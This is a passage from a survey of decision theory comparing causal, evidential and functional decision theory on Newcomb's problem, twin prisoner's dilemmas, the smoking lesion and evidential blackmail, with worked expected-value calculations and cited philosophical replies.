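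A separate defense of the Monday payment relies on a common view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational when made. On that view, someone who foresees Tuesday's purchase may reasonably pay to prevent it. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that CDT changes its advice in Newcomb's problem because the agent loses influence over the prediction, but that no such loss occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The only change is that the buyer now treats the purchase as a choice to make rather than an event to forecast. The defense also does not cover the single offer, which involves one decision and loses money on average.

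Changes to CDT have had mixed success. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help, because buying either box makes the other look better, and a buyer certain to decline would expect both boxes to be full. Following the plan one would have committed to on Monday avoids the 20-cent payment but not the loss in the single offer. A more promising change lets the buyer use several sets of probabilities instead of one exact set. He might consider one set on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is, and judge each act by the set that is worst for it. Buying either box is then worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so he declines. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so pays $1,000 more under every set of probabilities.

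Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". The qualifier "orthodox" is needed because they also discuss a modified theory that keeps two-boxing but declines the offer. Anyone who wants to keep CDT's usual way of forming and using probabilities must accept the loss or dismiss the case as irrelevant. EDT avoids the loss more simply, by treating the purchase of a box as evidence that the box is empty.

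## How evidential decision theory handles copies and predictors

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out evidential decision theory (EDT) in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, before the published debate over Newcomb's problem began. His theory treats acts, like states of the world, as propositions in which an agent can have more or less confidence. The agent can therefore ask what it would learn about the world from having performed a certain act. *Evidential Decision Theory* (Ahmed 2021) recommends thinking about what decisions reveal instead of what they cause.

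### Jeffrey's formula and its thresholds

An EDT agent divides the possibilities into states S₁, S₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. The value of an act A is

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(S₁ and A) + P(S₂ | A) × u(S₂ and A) + …

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives formulas for both theories for an agent whose surroundings contain a hidden state S₁, such as the contents of a box. The formulas differ only in that evidential decision theory uses P(S₁ | A), the agent's confidence in S₁ given that it does A, while causal decision theory (CDT) uses the unconditional P(S₁).

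EDT gives the same values however the agent divides the possibilities. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can divide them by whether the prediction is right or wrong, a division CDT has to exclude, or by whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent therefore doesn't need to know what causes what. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter from a philosophy course, lists this as an advantage and mentions that Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy.

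Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right with probability r, whichever choice the agent makes. The values are:

- One-boxing: r × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000

At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing is better when r × $2,000,000 is more than $1,001,000, or when the predictor's accuracy r is above 0.5005.

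A single accuracy figure can mislead if the predictor is better at forecasting one choice than the other. EDT recommends one-boxing when the probability that the box is full is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, because the thousand is a thousandth of the million. For example, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody is right about every one-boxer, but the choice gives no information about whether the box is full, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

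In the twin prisoner's dilemma, let q be the agent's confidence that the other player will match its choice. Cooperating has an expected value of q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q, and defecting has an expected value of q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q. Cooperating is therefore better when q is greater than 0.75. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold.

### Ahmed's defense

Arif Ahmed accepts the argument that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers leave with more money on average. He also looks for cases where the evidential answer is more obviously right than in Newcomb's problem. Weirich's (2015) review of Ahmed's 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes several of these cases and the replies causal theorists could make.

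In one case without a predictor, Alice is highly confident that past events determine what she does. She must take one of two bets on the proposition that past events cause her to take the second bet.

| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Second bet | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

The first bet pays $9 more whether the proposition is true or false, and Alice can't change the past, so CDT recommends it. But if she takes the first bet, the proposition is false and she loses $1. If she takes the second, it is true and she wins $1. Ahmed thinks she should plainly take the second. Causal theorists reply that someone who takes the first bet and loses $1 would have lost $10 on the second. To accept this, Alice has to imagine taking the second bet in a world whose past caused her to take the first. That combination is impossible, and a causal theorist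 who recommends defecting against an exact copy relies on a similar one.

Some two-boxers object that one-boxers knowingly give up $1,000. Ahmed responds with another case, in which the clear box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. A follower of CDT may take both boxes and bet on "right". This yields $25 whatever the prediction was, because the agent either finds nothing and wins $25 or finds $100 and loses $75. Taking one box and betting on "wrong" would have yielded $75 whatever the prediction was. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an EDT agent takes one box and bets on "right", for an average of 0.99 × $125 − 0.01 × $75 = $123.

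Weirich replies that an agent directly controls only its current choice, so rationality applies to single choices and not to sequences of choices. This reply is consistent, but it narrows the two-boxer's complaint, because it makes knowingly giving up money irrational only within a single choice.

Ahmed also extends Egan's Psychopath Button case by adding a costly button. Pressing it also kills all psychopaths, for a small fee, but isn't evidence that the person pressing it is a psychopath. CDT ranks the costly button above doing nothing, and the original button above the costly one because it has the same effect for free. If preferences are transitive, the original button must then rank above doing nothing, a conclusion most people reject. EDT ranks the costly button first, doing nothing second and the original button last. Weirich answers that changing the available options can change the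 reasons for preferring one option to another, so a causal theorist may give up transitivity across the three choices.

### Managing the news

In 1981 Lewis objected that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". As Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, the complaint is that an EDT agent will choose an act because it would be a sign of something good, even if a different act would do more good.

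One-boxing alone doesn't establish the charge. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, point out that some other theories recommend one-boxing for reasons unrelated to news. Cohesive decision theory, for example, recommends doing whatever the agent would have wanted to bind itself to at the start of its life, before anyone made predictions about it. A critic of EDT therefore needs a case where EDT gives a clearly wrong answer and rival theories don't.

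The smoking lesion was long the standard case against evidential decision theory (EDT). In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. People without it have a 1% risk, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. Suppose the agent believes that smokers have the lesion and abstainers don't. Under EDT, smoking is then worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000 and abstaining is worth $990,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, which gives up a harmless pleasure without reducing the risk of cancer. Everitt and colleagues prefer a version in which a parasite makes people ill and attracts them to cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten.

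### The tickle defense

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that EDT doesn't recommend abstaining from smoking. If a person chooses rationally, a lesion can affect their choice only through what they want and believe, for example by giving them a craving, which they can notice before they decide. Philosophers call such a signal a "tickle".

Suppose that 80% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Someone who feels the craving should then put their risk of cancer at 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 79.4%, whether they smoke or abstain. Smoking is worth $207,000 and abstaining $206,000, so EDT recommends smoking. The craving has already given them evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. An AI system that can read its own utility function would have this evidence from the start.

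*Functional Decision Theory* accepts that the defense works here and points out another fault in the example. If everyone followed EDT and abstained, smoking would not correlate with the lesion. The example therefore requires an agent who lives among people who decide in some other way and does not know it. Although Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT, they recommend that philosophers stop using the case.

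Eells extended the argument to Newcomb's problem, claiming that whatever lets a predictor forecast a rational agent's choice must also influence that choice through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows all these beliefs and desires has a "metatickle", and its choice then gives it no further evidence about what the box contains. On this view, EDT recommends two-boxing. Jeffrey argued similarly from the beliefs and desires an agent has at the end of deliberation, when it already knows what it is about to do.

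Skyrms objected that an EDT agent might never reach that point. While the agent is undecided, its choice is strong evidence about whether the box is full, so it leans toward one-boxing. As it becomes surer of one-boxing, the choice becomes weaker evidence. Once a full box is only 0.001 more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, the two options have the same expected value. The agent stops there, almost but not completely certain that it will take one box.

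Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces this result to Skyrms's assumption that the evidential link disappears only as the agent becomes certain of one act. He instead lets the link weaken throughout deliberation as the agent learns about its own inclinations. In this model, the agent ends up two-boxing from almost any starting point. Huttegger calls the proposal modest because the two theories can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

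### Whether the defense applies to a copy

The defense works well when the agent can discover what connects its choice to the rest of the world and still has a choice to make. This is true of a craving. It is also true of a predictor that uses only age and schooling, if the agent knows how people of its age and schooling choose.

An exact copy goes through the same calculation from beliefs and desires to an act. Even if the agent knows every belief and desire it shares with the copy, it may not know which act they lead to until it finishes calculating. Until then, its own choice remains conclusive evidence of the copy's choice. Introspection therefore doesn't remove this correlation, although it does remove the correlation in the lesion case.

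Jeffrey applied his version to the prisoner's dilemma. He held that a prisoner who has reached a decision already knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting. This is true of copies too, but by then the agent has already decided. The knowledge could change what the agent does only if the agent could depart from its decision without the copy doing the same. An agent that thinks it can do this will conclude that it should cooperate, notice that defecting would bring 3 instead of 2, and switch. Its copy reasons identically, so both defect and get 1 each.

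An evidentialist who extends the tickle defense to copies gives up the better payoff that made EDT attractive. *Functional Decision Theory* describes metatickles as pushing the agent's probability of one-boxing to zero, so that it takes both boxes. Ahmed uses the tickle defense for realistic cases with a common cause, such as the lesion, but still recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. This is defensible because self-knowledge removes the correlation with a gene but need not remove the correlation with a full simulation.

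### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed a case that the tickle defense can't explain away. An artificial agent that trades stocks sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force out the head of a company it has invested in and cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher also has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly whether it would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message.

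The researcher sends the message in two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will not pay. In the message, the researcher explains this procedure and asks for the money, but does not reveal which case is true.

An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. But its payment does not affect whether there is a scandal, and the researcher sends the message because the agent is the kind that pays.

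| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays | Gets the message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that refuses | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Agents who pay suffer as many scandals as agents who refuse. They lose an average of 0.996 × $100 million = $99.6 million more, all of it paid to the researcher. A CDT agent refuses, because paying costs $100 million and cannot affect whether there is a scandal.

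*Functional Decision Theory* has a smaller version, in which a homeowner hears a rumor of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage and receives a letter asking for $1,000. The paper calls this XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The sender makes no threat, and Yudkowsky objects in *termite dilemma* that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail.

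The tickle defense doesn't help because the correlation comes from the researcher's rule for sending messages, not from the agent's beliefs or desires. The message is honest, so even if the agent knows all its own motives and is nearly certain that it will pay, a refusal would still mean that there is a scandal. This holds only if the researcher predicts the act itself, including any last-minute slip. If the researcher could predict only the agent's settled intentions, an agent that knew it intended to pay could infer that there was no scandal and keep its money.

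The predictor also has to be extremely accurate for EDT to recommend paying, whereas Newcomb's problem doesn't require such accuracy. Suppose the researcher predicts payers and refusers with 99% accuracy. A refuser gets the message because of a scandal with probability 0.004 × 0.99 = 0.00396, and because of a mistaken prediction with probability 0.996 × 0.01 = 0.00996. A refuser who gets the message should therefore put the chance of a scandal at only 28%, for an expected loss of about $43 million, so EDT recommends refusing. When the prior chance of a scandal is 0.4%, as here, EDT recommends paying only if the accuracy is above about 99.8%. If the prior chance were 50%, an accuracy above 83.3% would be enough.

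### What evidential theorists reply

One reply is that among agents that have received the message, payers do better than refusers, losing $100 million rather than $150 million. The agent knows that it has received the message, so perhaps it should ignore the agents that haven't. Causal theorists reason the same way in Newcomb's problem when they compare only people whose boxes have the same contents. Evidentialists who object to that reasoning in Newcomb's problem can't easily rely on it in this case.

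Another reply is that EDT would have given better advice earlier. Before any message arrives, being a refuser is no evidence of a scandal, so EDT recommends a binding commitment to refuse. The agent would also pay someone to block the researcher's messages. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes the general point that agents may commit to future acts that they wouldn't endorse without the commitment. EDT's advice then depends on when the agent asks for it, as CDT's does, and an agent that had no chance to commit still pays. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a related case in which an EDT agent pays $1 to avoid seeing into Newcomb's opaque box, because it knows it would take both boxes once it had looked.

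Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests that the agent should wonder whether it is the real agent or a simulation that the researcher is running to make the prediction. A simulated agent sees the message whether or not there is a scandal, so an agent that sees the message and refuses can no longer be certain that there is a scandal. Treutlein argues that this uncertainty makes the agent reason more impartially, as if it didn't yet know which situation it was in. The comparison is then closer to $100.2 million against $0.6 million, which favors refusing. This argument depends on the researcher running something that the agent could mistake for itself, so it doesn't apply if the researcher proves what the code will do without running it.

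Isaacs and Levinstein constructed a case without a predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. He then goes through two rounds, with his memory erased between them. In each round a light flashes red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads; otherwise it flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red too. He is certain that he always decides the same way on seeing red.

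If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does, the light may be one he rigged in the earlier round, so it is weaker evidence of torture. How much weaker depends on how he should treat uncertainty about which round it is. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid that dispute by adding a second coin that makes the light bright in one round and dim in the other. The chance of torture if he pays is then about 86.7%, so EDT recommends paying if he cares enough about the difference. But payers see more red lights than non-payers and are tortured exactly as often.

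This is better evidence for Lewis's charge than one-boxing is, because John pays only to weaken a warning. The tickle defense doesn't apply, since the evidence concerns what he did in the other round. Isaacs and Levinstein say a twin could replace the memory loss, provided both twins are sure they will choose alike. They concede that requiring choices to be ratifiable would plausibly change EDT's answer, but they reject this requirement because it sometimes forbids every option. By their account, Ahmed understands the ostrich charge differently, and would apply it to a theory that recommended taking a pill to believe that everything is fine. EDT does not recommend this.

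### Acts that the agent is certain not to perform

EDT also cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain it won't perform. As *metatickles and ratificationism* explains, Jeffrey defines P(S | A) as P(S and A) divided by P(A), which is undefined when P(A) is zero. A deterministic program with an accurate enough description of itself would be certain which act it will perform, so it could not compare that act with any other.

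The usual remedy is to keep the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model of the world to give every available act a positive probability, even though they assume the agent chooses deterministically. Soares and Fallenstein find this kind of remedy unsatisfactory because the value of an unlikely act then depends on what the agent thinks would have made it happen.

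*Functional Decision Theory* gives the example of an EDT agent choosing between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit the agent and make it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, in which case it needs a $1,000 medical check-up. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, and would be worth about $100 − $1,000 = −$900. The agent therefore takes the $1, which confirms its expectation. An EDT agent that expects to take the $100 does so. A CDT agent takes the $100 whatever it expects, because doing so can't cause the cosmic ray.

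The same difficulty affects EDT's advice about copies. Suppose an agent is almost certain that it and its copy will defect, and thinks it could cooperate only if its own hardware malfunctioned. The copy has separate hardware, so it would presumably still defect. The agent therefore expects a payoff of 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and EDT recommends defecting. If the agent is instead uncertain about what their shared program will output, cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates too, and EDT recommends cooperating for a payoff of 2. Both cases use Jeffrey's formula, which doesn't specify which kind of uncertainty the agent should have.

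## How functional decision theory treats copies as one algorithm

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever anything runs or predicts that algorithm. An agent that faces a copy should therefore compare the possible outputs of the program they share, instead of imagining that its own hardware malfunctions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented the theory in 2017, and Soares and Levinstein defended it in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

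### Setting the output of a function

If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world add 6288 and 1048, both display 7336. Neither display causes the other, but anyone who reads one can infer the other. The calculators may also both be pink, but if the owner of one had bought a green model, the other would still be pink. *Functional Decision Theory* calls the link between the displays "subjunctive dependence" and treats the matching colors as mere correlation. The term also covers ordinary causation, but the kind relevant to copies is logical dependence.

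An agent applies FDT in four steps:

1. It draws a graph of the world, as in Pearl's version of causal decision theory (CDT), and adds a node for the output of its own decision function, given its current beliefs and observations.
2. It draws arrows from this node to whatever depends on the output, such as its own act, a copy's act or a predictor's forecast.
3. For each available act, it sets the node to that act and updates everything it can reach by following the arrows. It leaves the rest of the graph alone.
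4. It calculates the expected utility in each case and outputs the act with the highest.

The agent picks the act a with the highest E(U | do(F = a)), where F is the output of its decision function. CDT uses E(U | do(a)), which sets only the agent's physical act. The agent can include a node for F without circularity while still computing F, because it needs only a name for the result, not its value. A 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a data structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

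### The same problems under FDT

In Newcomb's problem, the function node has arrows to the agent's act and to the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, setting the node to one-boxing gives a 99% chance that the opaque box is full, for an expected $990,000. Setting it to two-boxing gives a 1% chance that the box is full, for an expected $11,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the same figures, but by treating the act as evidence of the prediction.

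An agent that reasons this way will be nearly certain that it one-boxes and that the box is full, yet it won't switch to take the extra thousand. To evaluate switching, it has to suppose that its function outputs two-boxing, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that output and left the box empty. The agent can reason like this without believing that any signal travels back in time.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the node for the algorithm's output has arrows to both players' acts. Setting it to cooperation gives the agent a payoff of 2 and setting it to defection gives 1, so an FDT agent cooperates. The agent compares the same two payoffs whatever it expects itself to do, even if it is almost certain that it will defect.

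The same calculation applies to groups. Suppose ten FDT agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they know that they all reason alike, each compares gaining $999,000 if all vote with gaining nothing if none do, and votes. CDT agents vote only if they already expect the other nine to. *Functional Decision Theory* applies the same idea to one person over time. Someone who wants to get fit but would rather skip today's exercise should reason that the same considerations will apply next week, so skipping today means skipping then too.

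In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion, unlike a predictor's forecast, does not depend on reasoning about what the agent will decide. The graph has no arrow from the decision function to the lesion or to cancer, so the risk of cancer is the same whichever output the function gives, and the agent smokes. In the paper's detailed version, the lesion changes what people want and therefore which function they run. People with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, people without it value smoking at −$1, and nobody knows which group they are in. An agent with the lesion considers changing the output of the function that people with the lesion run, which affects its own act only if it has the lesion. If it assigns a 20% probability to having the lesion, the expected gain from smoking is 0.2 × $1,000 = $200.

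Gibbard and Harper had argued that a rational agent can't consistently one-box and smoke. FDT recommends both.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| Twin dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion, without a tickle | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Evidential Blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

In Evidential Blackmail, setting the function to "refuse" affects in which cases the researcher sends the message, but not the chance of a scandal. The agent therefore compares an average loss of $0.6 million from refusing with $100.2 million from paying. It uses these averages even after the message arrives, because with a different output the message might not have come.

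FDT also gives stable advice in Death in Damascus. Suppose Death always correctly predicts where the agent will be, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. An FDT agent concludes that Death will be wherever it goes, so it stays and saves the $1,000. In Joyce's version of CDT, the agent ends its deliberation with a 50.05% chance of staying and a 49.95% chance of fleeing, so it spends $1,000 on a useless journey about half the time.

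### Timeless decision theory and Spohn's version

In 1969 Nozick asked one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases with a common cause, in which they would choose the dominant act. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, answers with a story about chewing gum. 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Gum itself lowers the risk. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die, and among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die.

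Yudkowsky then imagines a CDT agent that can bind itself in advance. It would bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction, but it has no reason to bind itself to avoiding gum, because avoiding it would not affect the gene. The two problems therefore differ even by CDT's standards.

Timeless decision theory was the direct forerunner of FDT. The paper *Timeless decision theory* describes how the theory adds nodes to causal graphs for abstract computations whose results the agent may not know, and treats the agent's decision as one of these computations.

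The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn used CDT to argue for one-boxing. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he recalls being a committed two-boxer from 1976 until the usual reply, that the predictor rewards irrationality, began to sound self-pitying to him. Spohn's graph separates the act from the "decision situation", the beliefs, desires and intention that cause it. Eells had supported two-boxing with a similar graph, in which some earlier factor influences both the decision situation and the prediction. Spohn instead makes the decision situation a cause of the prediction, so deciding to one-box helps fill the box by ordinary causation.

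This is easier to accept in the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the reward doesn't depend on drinking. By noon the person has no reason left to drink, so it seems that a rational person can't form the intention. Spohn answers that a decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The person should therefore decide to drink, and then do it without reconsidering.

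In Newcomb's problem, people may not start deliberating until after the predictor has filled the boxes. Spohn suggests that they then discover they were committed to one-boxing all along, and concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. His account also covers fewer cases than FDT, because it needs a causal route from the agent's decision to the prediction. If someone copied a program last week and both copies decide today, neither decision causes the other. Spohn's account would apply only if the original program was already committed to a choice when it was copied.

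### Supposing that a function had a different output

FDT requires an agent to suppose something impossible for every act it doesn't choose, because a mathematical function can't give two outputs for the same input. If the agent's function in fact outputs "cooperate", supposing that it outputs "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Statements about what would follow from such a supposition are called logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a satisfactory account of them as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

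In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz notes that mathematicians accept such consequences whenever they assume a claim to refute it. If FDT agents reasoned the same way, a false supposition about their output would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it holds a round square. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that a world with different arithmetic would have radically different laws of nature and might contain no atoms.

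The agent therefore has to accept some consequences of its supposition and ignore others, and nobody has a general rule for deciding which. Schwarz asks whether an agent that supposes a different output in one problem can hold its outputs in other problems fixed. If it can't, it may choose an act because a different act would be beneficial in a different problem. He also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent, since it would be certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out.

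Yudkowsky and Soares considered having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function. This doesn't help, because the predictor forecasts the function the agent actually uses. The agent would have to imagine the predictor treating its actual function as if it behaved like the different one, which raises the same difficulty. Schwarz wonders why the agent couldn't suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given act, which is at least possible. The agent would still need to know which copies and predictions change too.

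Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply is that FDT can take a graph of logical dependence as given, just as CDT takes a causal graph as given. But although Pearl has explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, no one has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They also note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison is limited because those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false, while an FDT agent that has finished its calculation knows its actual output.

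The researcher Abram Demski defends FDT in replies to MacAskill's post. Demski points to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, but says it has so far produced only conditionals closer in spirit to EDT's. Other attempts rely on what a program can prove about itself. Demski considers the difficulty serious enough to seem damning if a rival theory could avoid it, but doubts that any can. Demski also argued that causal counterfactuals must face the same difficulty because physics is mathematics, but withdrew this argument after another commenter observed that one can define a causal counterfactual by supposing a sudden change in a physical system's state.

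### When two systems run the same algorithm

To apply functional decision theory (FDT), an agent must know which other systems run its algorithm. MacAskill thinks there is no objective fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign where an ordinary one shows a minus. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator runs a different algorithm, which adds the numbers and reverses the sign of the result. If its users write positive numbers with a minus sign, it runs the ordinary algorithm in a different notation. The device is physically the same in both cases. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT recommends, depends on an arbitrary choice of how to read the predictor's symbols.

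The minus sign on its own is a weak objection to FDT. The theory requires only dependence, and the foreign display depends on the sum of the two numbers under either reading. Similarly, a predictor can put the money in the box whatever notation it uses for its forecast.

A harder problem is that people can match physical states to the steps of a computation in many ways. MacAskill says that, on most accounts of computation, very many physical processes run very many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match an agent's decision function step for step. An agent choosing between boxes would then have to imagine a different economy for each choice, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to the choice.

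Demski agrees that a successful account must exclude such matches, and that the lack of such an account is a big challenge for FDT. But Demski thinks other areas of philosophy need the account too. For example, anyone who believes that suffering depends on which computation a brain performs must assume there is a fact about which one it performs. The problem is more pressing when the predictor is a person with a rough mental picture of someone else's character than when engineers can check that two machines run the same code on the same input.

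### Predictors that use only statistics

Many predictors don't model the agent's reasoning. MacAskill's example is a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this link as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. The same goes for Neal's predictor, which sorts people into categories. In such cases, FDT recommends two-boxing even when EDT doesn't. MacAskill objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

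Demski replies that it isn't clear that anyone should one-box against such weak methods. Or a statistical pattern may hide some logical dependence. For example, perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it affects how they reason about the boxes. A Scot from this group who imagines choosing differently should imagine the rest of the group choosing differently too, although a shift of 10% may not be enough to change the prediction.

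Accepting two-boxing against a statistical predictor weakens one of the arguments for FDT, that one-boxers earn more. If a statistical predictor and a simulator are equally accurate, one-boxers earn the same average amount from both. A defender of FDT therefore can't justify treating the two cases differently by pointing to winnings alone, and has to argue that only the simulator's forecast would have been different if the agent's function had a different output.

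MacAskill adds that no sharp line separates the two kinds of predictor. Suppose a physical condition makes people likely to one-box and also, by some unrelated mechanism, causes money to be put in the box. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose a person examines the condition, works out which choice it will produce, and fills the box accordingly. FDT presumably now recommends one-boxing. Examiners who only partly understand what they are doing fall between these cases, so at some point a tiny difference in the examiner must reverse FDT's recommendation.

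Demski answers that any theory based on expected utility has such switching points, because a slight change can make the second-best act the best. The expected values FDT assigns can also change gradually if the agent is unsure whether the forecast depends on its function. Suppose the agent gives this dependence a probability of d and expects a dependent forecast to match its output perfectly. One-boxing then gains d × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so it is better when d is above 0.001. This helps only if there is a fact about whether the forecast depends on the agent's function, which MacAskill denies.

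### Whether an agent controls its copies

An FDT agent chooses as though it could determine what a distant copy does. In one sense it can, just as the person in Leslie's example can ensure a distant bird's death by throwing a stone. But the copy has the same power over the agent, so it is odd to say that either is in charge. It is better to say that their shared algorithm controls both bodies. On this view, if nothing distinguishes the two, "I" refers to both.

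The shared algorithm may be only a small part of each agent. Two people who work through the same simple game can do the same short calculation and make the same choice, but they would draw different pictures if asked, because a drawing depends on memories and tastes they don't share. So it would be misleading to say that one person controls the other, even if the same calculation determines both choices.

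The agent also doesn't change anything that has already happened. If its copy acted yesterday, that act was always going to be whatever the shared algorithm outputs. In a deterministic world, the agent's own next act is fixed too, yet people still say that the agent chooses it. *Functional Decision Theory* uses this parallel to answer the charge that FDT agents are deluded about their powers. It argues that any principled objection to the claim that they control a function's output would equally show that a deterministic CDT agent doesn't control its physical act.

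Schwarz rejects the claim that CDT also evaluates impossible situations. He says that when a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem considers taking one box, it imagines its decision function outputting one-boxing, which is an ordinary possibility, and holds the contents of the boxes fixed. This answer works well when the predictor is fallible, but less well for an exact copy, whose act can't differ from the agent's.

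### Choosing an act or choosing a kind of agent

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that its followers get more of what they want. MacAskill objects that CDT and EDT evaluate acts, whereas this argument seems to evaluate decision procedures and then approve whatever acts the best procedure recommends. Chess has a similar distinction between the rules of thumb that help players win and checkmate, which determines who has won. MacAskill prefers to apply CDT to acts and dispositions separately. Defecting can then be the right act even though it is better to be someone who cooperates, for instance because other people can recognize that disposition and respond to it.

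Schwarz argues that designers who want agents to cooperate can change what the agents value instead of how they decide. Suppose each player in the twin dilemma cares as much about the other's payoff as about its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2 + 2 = 4 to each, one-sided defection 3 + 0 = 3, and mutual defection 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperating is better by 1 whatever the copy does, so CDT recommends it. Schwarz accepts that such an agent would still two-box, but says Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours. His proposal is useful to designers, but it leaves open what an agent should do if it cares only about its own payoff.

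Demski rejects the separation between acts and procedures, and holds that the best procedure should lead to the best acts. If agents could choose which theory to use in future problems, those using CDT or EDT would often switch to FDT, whereas those using FDT would keep it.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim about winnings to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They concede that fairness is hard to define. For example, someone might punish anyone who acts the same way as a particular copy of an FDT agent. The punishment depends only on behavior, but the original agent always loses, while agents that follow other theories may escape. Schwarz adds that causal theorists can call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, since the outcome depends partly on the opaque box's contents, which the agent can't control.

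Critics have also looked for cases in which agents who follow FDT do worse. The best known is MacAskill's Bomb, where the agent can see what the predictor did. In a case from Schwarz, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he ends up worse off than a CDT agent who declines.

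A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that this story is inconsistent if every generation is certain to reason alike. Each ancestor had children only because the previous one faced the same choice, so the family line could never have started. Schwarz responded that he meant a case in which the father's choice was only probably the same, and that he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in that case.

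## Choosing a policy before seeing the evidence

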